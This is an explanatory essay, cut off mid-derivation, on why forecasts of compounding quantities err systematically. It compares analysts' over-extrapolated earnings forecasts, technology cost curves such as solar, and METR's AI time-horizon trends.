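# Systematic errors in forecasting compounding technologies, and what they imply for predicting AI progress

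## Forecast errors and compounding growth

Many of the quantities that investors and governments most want to forecast compound, including company profits, the world's solar capacity and the abilities of AI systems. Each year's growth builds on the level of the year before, so a modest error in the growth rate becomes a large error in the level within a few years. Economists, psychologists and statisticians have studied such errors for decades, mostly because so many of them repeat. Forecasters can do little about bad luck, but they can try to correct errors that run in the same direction year after year.

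### Who makes the forecasts

Stock analysts have left the longest and densest record. "Analyst" here usually means a "sell-side" analyst, who works for a broker or an investment bank and publishes earnings forecasts for a group of companies. Most of these forecasts cover the next few quarters or the next year or two. Many analysts also publish a long-term growth forecast, an estimate of a company's yearly earnings growth over the next three to five years. Data firms collect the figures and report the consensus forecast, which is the mean or median of analysts' published forecasts for the same figure. When a news story says that a company "beat expectations", it means that the company's results were better than the consensus.

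Energy agencies such as the International Energy Agency and the US Energy Information Administration publish projections, reaching decades ahead, of how much power the world will get from coal, gas, wind and solar. These projections are usually based on stated assumptions about policy.

Forecasts of AI come from a more mixed group. AI researchers answer surveys about when machines will reach particular milestones, and some publish their own predictions. Superforecasters, who have exceptional records in tournaments that score probability forecasts against what later happens, also make forecasts about AI. Anyone can submit a probability or a date on sites such as Metaculus, which combine the entries.

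### Error, bias and noise

The forecast error is the outcome minus the forecast, so a positive error means the forecast was too low. Some authors subtract the outcome from the forecast instead. The textbook chapter *Error measures*, for example, gives an error of +2 for a forecast of 10 followed by a demand of 8, which would be −2 here.

Suppose that an analyst forecasts the earnings per share, in dollars, of four companies.

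| Company | Forecast | Outcome | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 7 | −3 |
| B | 12 | 11 | −1 |
| C | 14 | 10 | −4 |
| D | 15 | 15 | 0 |

The errors average −2, so this analyst's forecasts were $2 too high on average. Subtracting that average leaves −1, +1, −2 and +2, which average zero. Bias is the part of forecast errors that has a predictable direction, and noise is the remaining, unpredictable scatter. The mean squared error is the squared bias plus the average squared noise, here 4 + 2.5 = 6.5.

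If the analyst had subtracted $2 from every forecast, only the 2.5 would have been left. But four companies are far too few to show that the bias was predictable, and a correction helps only if the bias persists. Averaging many analysts' forecasts cancels much of the noise if the analysts err independently, but it does not remove a bias they share.

Van Binsbergen, Han and Lopez-Lira (2020), in *Man vs. Machine Learning*, estimated the bias in analysts' earnings forecasts before the outcomes were known. They built a machine-learning model to produce an unbiased forecast of each company's earnings and measured the bias as the gap between the analysts' forecast and the model's. On average, the analysts' forecasts were too high.

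### Compounding growth and doubling time

Compounding growth, also called exponential growth, multiplies a quantity by a roughly constant factor in each period, whereas linear growth adds a constant amount. A quantity that starts at $X_0$ and is multiplied by $g$ every year reaches $X_0 g^t$ after $t$ years.

People often describe compounding growth by its doubling time, the time the quantity takes to double. A doubling time of $T$ months corresponds to a yearly growth factor of $2^{12/T}$. A quantity that doubles every seven months grows by a factor of about 3.3 a year, and one that doubles every three and a half months grows by a factor of nearly 11. Halving the doubling time squares the yearly factor, which is easy to miss when comparing doubling times in months.

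Steady compounding appears as a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis, since $\log X_t = \log X_0 + t \log g$. The slope, $\log g$, gives the growth rate.

### Benchmarks and time horizons

AI ability has no natural unit like dollars for earnings or gigawatts for solar capacity. The usual substitute is a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for AI systems, but a score cannot pass 100% and so cannot compound for long. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) also pointed out in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* that individual benchmarks saturate faster and faster, which leaves no common scale for comparing systems of very different ability.

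Their alternative was the time horizon: the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that an AI system completes with a stated success rate, usually 50%. Kwa and colleagues work at METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI systems. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest took a person a second or so, and one of the harder ones, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, took eight hours. For most tasks they timed skilled professionals and took the geometric mean of the successful attempts; for the rest they used estimates. They then ran each AI system about eight times on every task and fitted a curve:

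$$p_{\text{success}} = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

Here $t$ is the time the task takes a human, $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1 and equals one half at zero. So the system succeeds half the time when $t = h$, and $h$ is its 50% time horizon.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a time horizon as a measure of a task's difficulty. It is often mistaken for the length of time an AI system can work alone, but METR notes that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Another common mistake is to read a two-hour horizon as a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always succeeded at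 roughly a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025. Kwa and colleagues regressed the logarithm of the horizon on each model's release date and estimated a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. More recent growth appears faster. Using a larger set of 228 tasks, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. The old task set had given 165 days for the period since 2023, so part of the difference came from the change in tasks.

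The outcome that an AI forecaster tries to predict is thus itself an estimate, and some of any forecast error comes from the measurement. How much depends on whether the forecast is of the doubling time or of the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data while allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between individual people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This makes sense because multiplying every horizon by the same number moves the line on a logarithmic chart up or down without changing its slope.

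Equal ratios of human time also need not be equal steps in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) estimated from the data how difficulty for AI rises with human time, and found that it barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. They did not dispute that the horizons have grown exponentially.

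In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR update from November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also report that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, a news report on that update, the newest models finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task that models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The human times in the new task set are mostly estimates. On the few tasks that called for judgment, such as designing an evaluation that METR could use in its own research, the models still fell short of people.

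### A straight line against a doubling

Suppose the time horizon rises from 30 to 60 minutes in seven months, and a forecaster wants to predict its value 24 months later. Linear extrapolation adds 30 minutes every seven months, or 30 × 24/7 ≈ 103 minutes in total, and gives a forecast of 163 minutes. Exponential extrapolation doubles the horizon every seven months, which multiplies 60 by $2^{24/7}$, about 10.8, and gives 646 minutes.

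| Months later | Straight line (minutes) | Continued doubling (minutes) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 60 | 1.0 |
| 7 | 90 | 120 | 1.3 |
| 14 | 120 | 240 | 2.0 |
| 24 | 163 | 646 | 4.0 |

Both methods fit the two known points perfectly, so those points cannot show which is better. The next measurement would not help much either, because it would be too uncertain to reveal a 1.3-fold difference between the forecasts. For example, METR's estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, was also 60 minutes, with an interval from 32 to 106. By the time the forecasts differ clearly, the forecaster will have relied on one of them for a year or more.

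Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the straight line gives a time horizon of 150 minutes after twenty-one months, and the seven-month doubling gives 480 minutes, or eight hours. Both are far below a working week, which is about 2,400 minutes. The comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks in between, but the gap is too wide for that to matter much. The exponential had the right shape but was still too low because the doubling time had shortened.

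### A wrong growth rate, and how to score it

Take a forecaster who accepts that a quantity compounds and expects it to grow 2.5 times a year, when the true figure is 4 times. In doubling times, that is nine months against six. Starting both at 1:

| Years ahead | Forecast | Outcome | Too low by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 4 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 6.25 | 16 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 15.6 | 64 | 4.1 |

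The forecaster made only one mistake, but the error, defined earlier as outcome minus forecast, grows from 1.5 to 9.75 to 48.4, so an average of the three mostly reflects the final year. Averaging percentage errors instead penalizes overestimates more than underestimates, because a forecast of a positive quantity can never be more than 100% too low but can be any amount too high. Measured against the outcome, the three-year forecast of 15.6 is 76% too low. If the forecast had been 64 and the outcome 15.6, the forecast would have been 310% too high.

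Using ratios removes the asymmetry, and taking their logarithms makes errors from successive years add. The logarithmic error, $\log_2(\text{outcome}/\text{forecast})$, is measured in doublings. The forecaster above is 0.68 doublings too low after one year, 1.36 after two and 2.03 after three. Dividing each error by the number of years gives 0.68, the size of the original mistake. Errors are positive when the forecast was too low and negative when it was too high, so the swapped forecast has an error of −2.03.

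Log errors don't work for company earnings, which can be negative, and percentage errors also fail at zero. In *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, Hyndman and Koehler (2006) showed that the measures used in two well-known forecasting competitions could be infinite or undefined in ordinary situations. They proposed dividing each error by the typical size of error on the data already available. For earnings, a scaled error of some kind is often the only practical choice. For solar capacity or time horizons, which stay above zero and range over several orders of magnitude, log errors are the natural choice.

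### Errors in opposite directions

Analysts' earnings forecasts tend to be too high, and van Binsbergen and colleagues found that this upward bias grew with the forecast horizon. Overestimating the growth rate would be enough to produce that pattern, because the error compounds. An analyst who expects earnings to grow 20% a year for five years, when they grow 10%, forecasts final earnings about 1.5 times the actual figure. The overestimates are largest for companies that have recently grown fast.

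Forecasters have also underestimated some technologies. Energy agencies projected far too little solar power for years, and many forecasts of AI have been too low. Expertise does not obviously prevent this error. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress and now works at METR, guessed that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, a little above what the long-run trend implied. Within weeks METR had measured a new model at about 12 hours, though with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. By March, Cotra had raised the guess to more than 100 hours, as *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains. One forecaster's miss could be noise, and the "again" in the title is only a hint of systematic error.

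People who could see a compounding quantity's past growth have tended to forecast too high for company earnings and too low in other fields, such as solar power, so the lessons from their records conflict. A forecaster who learns caution from the earnings analysts, and cuts an expected growth rate from 4 times a year to 2.5 times, may end up too low by a factor of about 4 after three years. A forecaster who learns from solar power to extrapolate past growth would expect a company that quadrupled its earnings last year to earn 64 times as much in three years.

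## Whether fast growth lasts, in companies and in technologies

The right forecast for something that has grown fast depends on the persistence of its growth: how much of an unusually high or low growth rate carries over into later years. A simple way to write this is

$$\text{expected growth} = \bar g + \rho\,(g_{\text{past}} - \bar g)$$

where $\bar g$ is the average growth rate of comparable cases, $g_{\text{past}}$ is the rate so far and $\rho$ is the persistence. If $\rho$ is 0, past growth is useless for forecasting and the average is the best guess. If $\rho$ is 1, the forecaster should extrapolate. For a company whose earnings have grown 40% a year while the average company managed 10%, a persistence of 0 implies that earnings will grow 1.6-fold over five years, and a persistence of 1 implies 5.4-fold.

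Nobody can observe in advance how long a company's growth will last, so forecasters use base rates. A base rate is how often an outcome has occurred among comparable past cases. Here, it is how often fast-growing companies kept growing fast.

### Runs of growth in company earnings

Chan, Karceski and Lakonishok (2003), in *The Level and Persistence of Growth Rates*, calculated this base rate for companies listed in the United States. At the end of each year from 1951 to 1997, they took every company in a large accounting database, about 2,900 in an average year, and followed each for up to ten years. They measured growth per share in sales, operating income before depreciation, and income before extraordinary items (roughly what investors mean by earnings).

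One spectacular year can make a ten-year growth rate look impressive, so they counted runs instead. A company had a five-year run if it grew faster than the median company in each of the five years. If growth in one year had no bearing on growth in the next, each company would have a 50% chance of beating the median each year, and a share $0.5^n$ of companies would do it $n$ years in a row.

| Measure | Above the median five years running | Above the median ten years running |
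|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% | 0.9% |
| Operating income | 3.6% | 0.3% |
| Earnings | 3.0% | 0.2% |
| Chance alone | 3.1% | 0.1% |

Companies sustained fast earnings growth about as often as chance would predict. On average, 57 of the 1,884 companies that survived five years had above-median earnings growth in every one of those years, and chance alone would have produced 59. Over ten years, 2 of 1,265 companies did so, against an expected 1. Sales growth did persist, with twice as many five-year runs as chance would produce.

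Past growth was also little help in predicting later growth. Among companies that beat the median for earnings growth three years in a row and survived another three years, 12.5% beat it in each of the next three, the share expected by chance. For sales growth, the share was 22.8%. Among technology and pharmaceutical companies, which many investors regard as reliable growers, 4.1% beat the median for earnings growth five years in a row. That was 14 companies, compared with the 10 expected by chance.

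Requiring a company to beat the median growth rate every year is a strict test, since one mediocre year ends a run. But when Chan and colleagues required only eight years out of ten, 4.8% of companies succeeded, against 4.4% expected by chance. The disappearance of failed companies can't explain the result either, because survivors tend to grow faster than companies that drop out, which should have produced extra runs. A better objection is that earnings are noisy. A one-off loss lowers growth this year and raises it next year, which breaks up runs even in a company whose underlying business is growing steadily. Operating income is less erratic and had slightly more runs than expected by chance, so there may be a little persistence that the earnings figures hide.

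About a tenth of the companies that lasted ten years increased their earnings by more than 20% a year, but it was hard to tell in advance which ones would. Analysts' long-term growth forecasts nonetheless differ widely from company to company. Chan and colleagues considered a share priced at 100 times earnings. If that multiple falls to 20 over ten years, the company's earnings must grow 29% a year for the investor to earn 10% a year. Only about one company in twenty had grown that fast.

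### Moore's law and the experience curve

The record for technologies is different. Gordon Moore, a former chief executive of Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Researchers now use "Moore's law" for the more general claim that a technology's unit cost falls by a constant percentage each year. An older rule comes from Theodore Wright's 1936 study of the cost of making aeroplanes. Under Wright's law, also called the experience curve, unit cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles. The usual explanation is that manufacturers learn by doing.

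In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) compared these two laws and four others using hindcasts, which forecast past outcomes from only the data available before them. They collected between 10 and 39 years of cost and production data for each of 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware, solar power and beer. For each past year, they fitted every law to the earlier data, forecast the later costs and measured the errors on a logarithmic scale.

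Wright's law gave the best forecasts, and Moore's was close behind. A formula that combined the two fitted the past well but forecast very badly, a standard sign of overfitting, so Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison. A law based only on each year's production did worse at short horizons, so accumulated experience seems to have some predictive value. But the choice of law mattered little, since errors differed about ten times as much between technologies as between laws.

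Moore's and Wright's laws come out nearly level because production usually grows exponentially too. Suppose that cost falls as $c = c_0 e^{-at}$ while cumulative production grows as $x = x_0 e^{bt}$. Solving the second equation for time and putting the result into the first gives

$$c = c_0 \left(\frac{x}{x_0}\right)^{-a/b}$$

which is Wright's law. For example, the cost of solar modules fell by about 10% a year after 1980, and solar production was doubling roughly every three years. Three years of such declines cut the cost by about a quarter, so "10% a year" and "a quarter per doubling" describe the same history.

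The two laws would give different forecasts if production growth changed. Suppose a government subsidizes solar panels and production starts to double every two years. Costs would then fall faster under Wright's law but at the same rate as before under Moore's law. Nagy and colleagues could not settle which law is right, because their data included too few technologies whose production had not grown exponentially.

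### How the error grows with the horizon

In *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015), Farmer and Lafond asked how far a forecaster should trust such a trend. They modelled the logarithm of a technology's cost, $y_t$, as a random walk with drift:

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t$$

Every year the log cost moves by a steady amount $\mu$, the drift, plus a random shock $n_t$ with standard deviation $K$. Shocks are permanent in this model. After a bad year, costs continue from the new, higher level and do not return to the old trend line. The forecast is therefore the latest cost extended at the average past rate, and the error has two sources. New shocks pile up over the horizon $\tau$, and the forecaster has only estimated $\mu$, from the last $m$ yearly changes, so any mistake in it grows with every year ahead. Together they give a typical (root-mean-square) error in the log cost of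 about

$$\hat K\,\sqrt{\Big(\tau + \tau^2/m\Big)\cdot\frac{m-1}{m-3}}$$

where $\hat K$ is the estimate of $K$ from the same data.

The $\tau$ term comes from the new shocks and the $\tau^2/m$ term from the error in the estimated drift. The last fraction allows for the uncertainty in $\hat K$ and is close to 1 when there are many years of data.

Solar modules, for example, cost $0.82 per watt in 2013, and 33 yearly changes gave a drift of −0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.15. The forecast for 2030, 17 years later, is 0.82 × $e^{-1.7}$, or about 15 cents. The formula gives a typical error of 0.79 in natural logarithms, a factor of 2.2 either way, so a price between 7 and 33 cents would be unsurprising. The table lists the typical factor for other horizons and shorter records, with the standard deviation held at 0.15.

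| Yearly changes in the data | 5 years ahead | 10 years ahead | 17 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 6.3 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| 33 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 2.2 |

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 6,391 hindcasts of 53 technologies. Each hindcast used only five yearly changes to forecast up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the horizon as the formula implies, but the squared errors were about twice as large as it predicts. The likely reason is that unusually fast years tend to follow fast ones, and slow years slow ones. Once they allowed for this, the formula matched the errors well. For solar modules, the correction raises the estimated chance of a higher price in 2030 than in 2013 from 1–2% to about 5%.

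Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts became more accurate as they used longer stretches of data, up to 16 yearly changes, the longest stretch available for enough of the technologies. If growth rates had drifted a great deal, old data would have made the forecasts worse. In these technologies, a growth rate measured over many years remained a good guide to the future.

Their choice of technologies makes this result look somewhat better than it should. They started with 66 and dropped 13 whose costs showed no significant improvement over the whole record, including nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. A forecaster in the middle of that record would not have known which technologies to leave out. The remaining 53 were in the database because somebody had kept data on them, and people rarely keep long records of technologies that fail early. Even among these, progress was slightly slower than forecast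 at long horizons, though the gap was not statistically significant up to 11 years ahead.

### Why competition treats companies and technologies differently

High profits attract rivals, who copy the product or undercut its price. A company can keep its sales growing by discounting, offering easy credit or opening more stores, but doing so shrinks its margins. Chan and colleagues pointed to the Internet companies of the late 1990s, whose sales grew quickly while their losses mounted. Companies that remain in an unprofitable business, meanwhile, can recover once others have left it. Both effects pull earnings growth back towards normal.

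Copying erodes a company's advantage but helps a technology keep improving. If one manufacturer finds a cheaper way to make solar panels and the others adopt it, the inventor loses its lead, but customers still get cheaper panels. The next improvement, whoever makes it, starts from that lower cost.

The combined profits of companies also cannot outgrow the economy for long, because they would become an absurdly large share of it. After allowing for dividends and inflation, the median company's earnings grew about 3.5% a year over ten years, almost the same rate as the US economy. Economic growth does not limit how far the cost of a transistor can fall, though physics may.

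### S-curves and hidden ceilings

Exponential growth cannot continue forever in a finite world. Many forecasters therefore expect an S-curve, in which growth is nearly exponential at first, slows at an inflection point and then flattens towards a ceiling. The usual version is the logistic curve:

$$H(t) = \frac{L}{1 + e^{-k(t - t_0)}}$$

Here $L$ is the ceiling, $t_0$ is the inflection point, where $H$ reaches half of $L$, and $k$ is the early growth rate.

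Long before the inflection, the curve is almost exactly $L e^{-kt_0} e^{kt}$. The data then determine the product $L e^{-kt_0}$ but not $L$ and $t_0$ separately, so a ceiling a hundred times higher fits equally well if the inflection comes later. The growth rate is $k(1 - H/L)$, so a quantity that has reached a tenth of its ceiling is growing only 10% more slowly than at the start. For AI's time horizons, a doubling time of 207 days would have lengthened to 230 days by then. A forecaster could easily miss that slowdown, because 230 days is within the 166-to-240-day interval that Kwa and colleagues gave for their estimate. METR gives this as a reason not to fit logistic curves to its data, because small changes in the data can lead to "wildly different asymptotes".

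Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to METR's time-horizon estimates for 15 leading models released up to November 2025. They found that the inflection had already passed, on 6 June 2025. Their curve fitted much better than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340. They acknowledged that this comparison favours the S-curve, because they chose it to minimize squared errors in minutes, while METR fitted its exponential to the logarithms of the horizons. Squared errors in minutes give almost all the weight to recent models. Putting GPT-4's horizon of about five minutes at zero would add only about 29 to the sum of squared errors, while missing a two-hour horizon by 20 minutes would add 400.

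The fit also implied a low ceiling. The models closest to the inflection date, o3 and Grok 4, had horizons of 94 and 109 minutes, which puts the ceiling at roughly 200 minutes, or 3.3 hours. The preprint is dated 9 February 2026. Eleven days later, METR added Claude Opus 4.6, with a horizon of about 12 hours. Even the lower end of its interval, which Cotra gives as 5.3 hours, was above the ceiling.

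Ge and colleagues' second model treats a system's horizon as the product of two S-curves, one for the base model and one for the "reasoning" that developers began training into models in 2024. They dated the inflection points to November 2024 and June 2026. METR's November 2026 update showed no slowdown after the later date on tasks with checkable answers. But the idea behind the model deserves more weight than its dates. The growth rate of a product is the sum of its parts' growth rates, so a series of S-curves can look like one long exponential if new ones begin while old ones flatten. Extrapolating METR's trend therefore assumes that developers will keep finding new methods at about the usual pace. Ge and colleagues acknowledged that breakthroughs have been common in the past decade, and they did not rule out continued exponential growth. The 53 technologies are some evidence for that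 assumption, since their records include several clear breaks in trend and the forecasts still held up on average.

### Which case AI resembles

AI progress as a whole looks more like the growth of a technology than the growth of a company. The 15 leading models that Ge and colleagues studied came from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and the trend continued as the lead passed from one company to another. But the base rate from Chan and colleagues applies to the profits of any one of these companies.

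So far the trend has persisted and steepened. METR estimates a doubling time of 196 days for 2019 to 2025, or growth of about 3.6 times a year. Its estimates work out at 6.9 times a year for models released since 2023 and 17 times for those released since 2024. The last figure is uncertain, because METR's older task set gives a doubling time of 109 days for the same period, or about 10 times a year. The new tasks lowered METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the one for GPT-5 by 55%, which makes the trend steeper. The 3.6-month doubling time from the November 2026 update also works out at about 10 times a year.

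Some of the acceleration could come from how time horizons are measured. If, as Nguyen and Fithian found, tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes, models would move through that range quickly, and they passed through it in 2023 and 2024. This cannot explain the later growth, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already past that range in February 2025, with a horizon of 60 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours a year later, which implies a doubling every three to four months, although the uncertainty about the 12-hour figure is large.

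Forecasters must therefore choose between a short recent record, which gives a poor estimate of the drift, and a longer one over which the growth rate has changed. Farmer and Lafond's technologies mostly did not pose this problem. In their model only the first and last observations determine the estimated drift, so measuring more AI models within the same two years does not help much. If a forecaster uses two years of data to look three years ahead, the $\tau^2/m$ term is 4.5, larger than the 3 that comes from new shocks, and the formula's last fraction is undefined for so short a record. Using all seven years cuts the term to 1.3, but this assumes a constant growth rate, and the rate has changed. Extrapolating the long-run doubling time gave a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, but the newest models had reached about a working week by November. Nagy and colleagues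 noted a similar pattern in information technology, where progress over long periods has been faster than exponential.

The best argument that the pace will slow is that computing budgets limit one source of recent progress. In early 2026 a forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, argued that developers had sped up progress by rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from attempts that earn a reward. The post argued that reinforcement learning had started as a small share of computing budgets and could not keep growing faster than the budgets for long. The author's best guess was that doubling times would begin to lengthen during 2026 and return to seven months in 2027. By November 2026 there was little sign that they were lengthening.

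Growth in the supply of computing power has slowed, however. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that new computing capacity was growing about 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. On a logarithmic scale, that halves the growth rate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that 46% of the growth in time horizons came from better algorithms and the rest from more computing power. If computing power's contribution had also halved, the doubling time for time horizons would have lengthened from 131 days to about 180. It shortened instead, so other sources of progress must have made up the difference. This calculation is crude because it uses new chips sold worldwide as a stand-in for the computing power behind the leading models, and because a slower supply may take years to have its full effect.

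AI may be one of those other sources. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own research work probably accounted for most of the increase, according to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR wrote that much of the removed material had several plausible interpretations. Solar panels and company earnings do not provide a base rate for a technology that does part of the research on its successors.

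Such a feedback loop would make forecasts based on past growth rates too low, unless something else holds progress back. Davidson (2026) argued in *Updates from METR report* that a twofold speed-up from extra research labour, without a matching increase in computing power, rules out the strongest claims that computing power limits progress. The speed-up does not rule out a limit that appears later, for instance if the best new algorithms only emerge from ever larger training runs.

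The trend may also cover only part of what people mean by AI progress. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, attributes much of the progress in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning, which works best when a computer can check the answer. It is harder to use where success is vague or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Forecasters therefore have seven years of steady compounding to extrapolate for well-specified software tasks, but hardly any record for AI's judgment.

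## Expecting a company's past growth to continue

Chan and colleagues found that a few years of fast earnings growth are a poor guide to a company's next few years. Analysts still expect some companies' earnings to grow nearly ten times as fast as others'. Part of that difference comes from over-extrapolation, or expecting more of a company's unusual growth to last than actually does. An analyst who over-extrapolates sets the persistence $\rho$ too high in the formula for expected growth.

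An optimistic analyst makes a different error and forecasts too much growth whatever the company's past. Suppose the average company's earnings grow 10% a year and the true persistence is 0.1. The best forecast is then 13% for a company that has been growing 40% a year and 7% for one that has been shrinking 20% a year. The table compares an analyst who assumes a persistence of 0.5, one who knows the true persistence but adds 15 percentage points to every forecast, and one who makes both errors.

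| Analyst | Forecast for the fast grower | Error (points) | Forecast for the shrinking company | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over-extrapolates | 25% | −12 | −5% | +12 |
| Is optimistic | 28% | −15 | 22% | −15 |
| Does both | 40% | −27 | 10% | −3 |

When forecasters over-extrapolate past growth, their errors cancel out across companies, so the average error doesn't reveal the bias. Researchers instead sort companies by forecast growth and compare the errors for those with the highest and lowest forecasts.

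### Forecasts that are too extreme

In a 1990 study, Werner De Bondt and Richard Thaler compared the earnings changes that analysts forecast with the changes that followed. De Bondt summarized the result in *Earnings Forecasts and Share Price Reversals* (1992), reporting that forecasts one and two years ahead were systematically too extreme. Analysts had essentially no ability to predict how earnings would change from the current year to the next.

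This is not quite the same as over-extrapolation. De Bondt noted that past earnings and share-price trends directly explained only a small part of the differences between forecasts. Analysts were giving too much weight to something that could not be identified from the data.

De Bondt then asked whether investors made the same mistake. If they did, shares in companies with high growth forecasts would be overpriced at first and earn poor returns once results disappointed. Every April from 1976 to 1984, De Bondt ranked companies by their forecast growth and followed their shares for the next 21 months. Betting against the analysts made money, and it made more with longer-term forecasts. The evidence on five-year forecasts was thin, since De Bondt had them only for 1982 to 1984.

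La Porta's *Expectations and the Cross-Section of Stock Returns* (1996) also found that investors could profit by betting against analysts' forecasts, and concluded that expectations of future earnings growth were too extreme. There was an old argument about whether shares that are cheap relative to earnings tend to do well because they are riskier or because investors expect too little of the companies. La Porta's evidence supported the second explanation.

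### The top tenth and the bottom tenth

La Porta and three co-authors returned to the question with 20 more years of data in *Diagnostic Expectations and Stock Returns* (Bordalo, Gennaioli et al., 2019). Each December from 1981 to 2015, they ranked US companies by average long-term growth forecast and divided them into ten equal groups of about 236.

| | Bottom tenth | Top tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast earnings growth per year | 4% | 38% |
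| Years since the shares were first listed | 27.5 | 6.8 |
| Share of companies making a profit | 88% | 69% |
| Earnings per share when ranked (three years earlier = 1) | 0.92 | 1.56 |
| Share return over the next year | 15% | 3% |

Companies reached the top tenth after growing fast, but a rise from 1 to 1.56 in three years is only about 16% a year, and analysts expected more than twice that. This suggests that analysts were doing more than extending a trend, though the comparison is loose because the growth figure leaves out companies that were making losses three years earlier.

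Growth then slowed. Earnings per share in the top tenth rose from 0.16 to 0.21 over the next three years, or about 9.5% a year, while Bordalo and colleagues put the level implied by the forecasts at 0.70. Growth of 38% a year would give only about 0.42, and they do not explain the difference. Averaging companies with very different earnings and forecasts may account for some of it. Even 0.42 is twice the actual earnings per share.

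Analysts in this sample forecast that earnings would grow 39% a year for companies in the top tenth and an average of about 14% a year for the other nine groups. Over five years, earnings actually grew about 11% a year for the top tenth and about 8% for the rest. The forecasts were about 28 points too high for the top tenth and 6 points too high for the rest. The 6-point error looks like optimism, but optimism alone would not explain the extra 22 points for the top tenth. This split is rough because the growth figures cover only companies that were profitable at both the start and the end of the five years.

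Bordalo and colleagues also tested whether analysts overreact to news, using a method from research on inflation forecasts. They treated each change in a growth forecast as a summary of the news analysts had received, and checked whether it predicted the forecast error. For every 10 points by which analysts had raised a forecast over the previous three years, growth over the next five years fell about 3 points further short of the new forecast. If analysts had reacted correctly, changes in their forecasts would not have predicted their errors. The link was weaker for changes made over a single year, and analysts' forecasts of earnings one or two years ahead showed some underreaction.

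### Diagnostic expectations

Bordalo and colleagues explain the overreaction with the representativeness heuristic, an idea from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. People tend to overestimate the probability of an outcome that is typical of the evidence they see. A doctor who sees a positive test result thinks of a sick patient, because sickness is much more common among people who test positive than among people in general. But if the disease is rare, most people who test positive may still be healthy.

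In the formal version, called diagnostic expectations, people give extra weight to whatever the news has made more likely:

$$p_\theta \propto p_{\text{now}}\left(\frac{p_{\text{now}}}{p_{\text{before}}}\right)^{\theta}$$

Here $p_{\text{before}}$ is the correct probability of an outcome before the news, $p_{\text{now}}$ is the correct probability after it, and $p_\theta$ is the probability people assign. The parameter $\theta$ measures the strength of the distortion, and a value of 0 means people judge correctly.

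Suppose that 2% of all companies go on to exceptional growth, and 6% of those that have just reported excellent results do. The news has tripled the probability, so exceptional growth is now highly representative of these companies. With $\theta = 0.9$, exceptional growth gets a weight of $0.06 \times 3^{0.9} \approx 0.161$ and ordinary growth gets $0.94 \times (0.94/0.98)^{0.9} \approx 0.905$. Once the weights are rescaled to add up to one, the analyst assigns exceptional growth a probability of about 15%. The analyst is right to raise the probability above 2%, but the correct probability is 6%.

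To forecast earnings, Bordalo and colleagues assume that a company has an underlying earning power, $f$, which changes slowly. Reported earnings reflect $f$ plus one-off gains and losses, so the analyst has to estimate $f$ in steps. The analyst starts by carrying the old estimate forward as $a\hat f_{t-1}$, where $a$ is the persistence of earning power. Comparing the latest earnings with what this estimate implied gives the surprise, $s_t$. A rational analyst then moves the estimate by a fraction $K$ of the surprise:

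$$\hat f_t = a\hat f_{t-1} + K s_t$$

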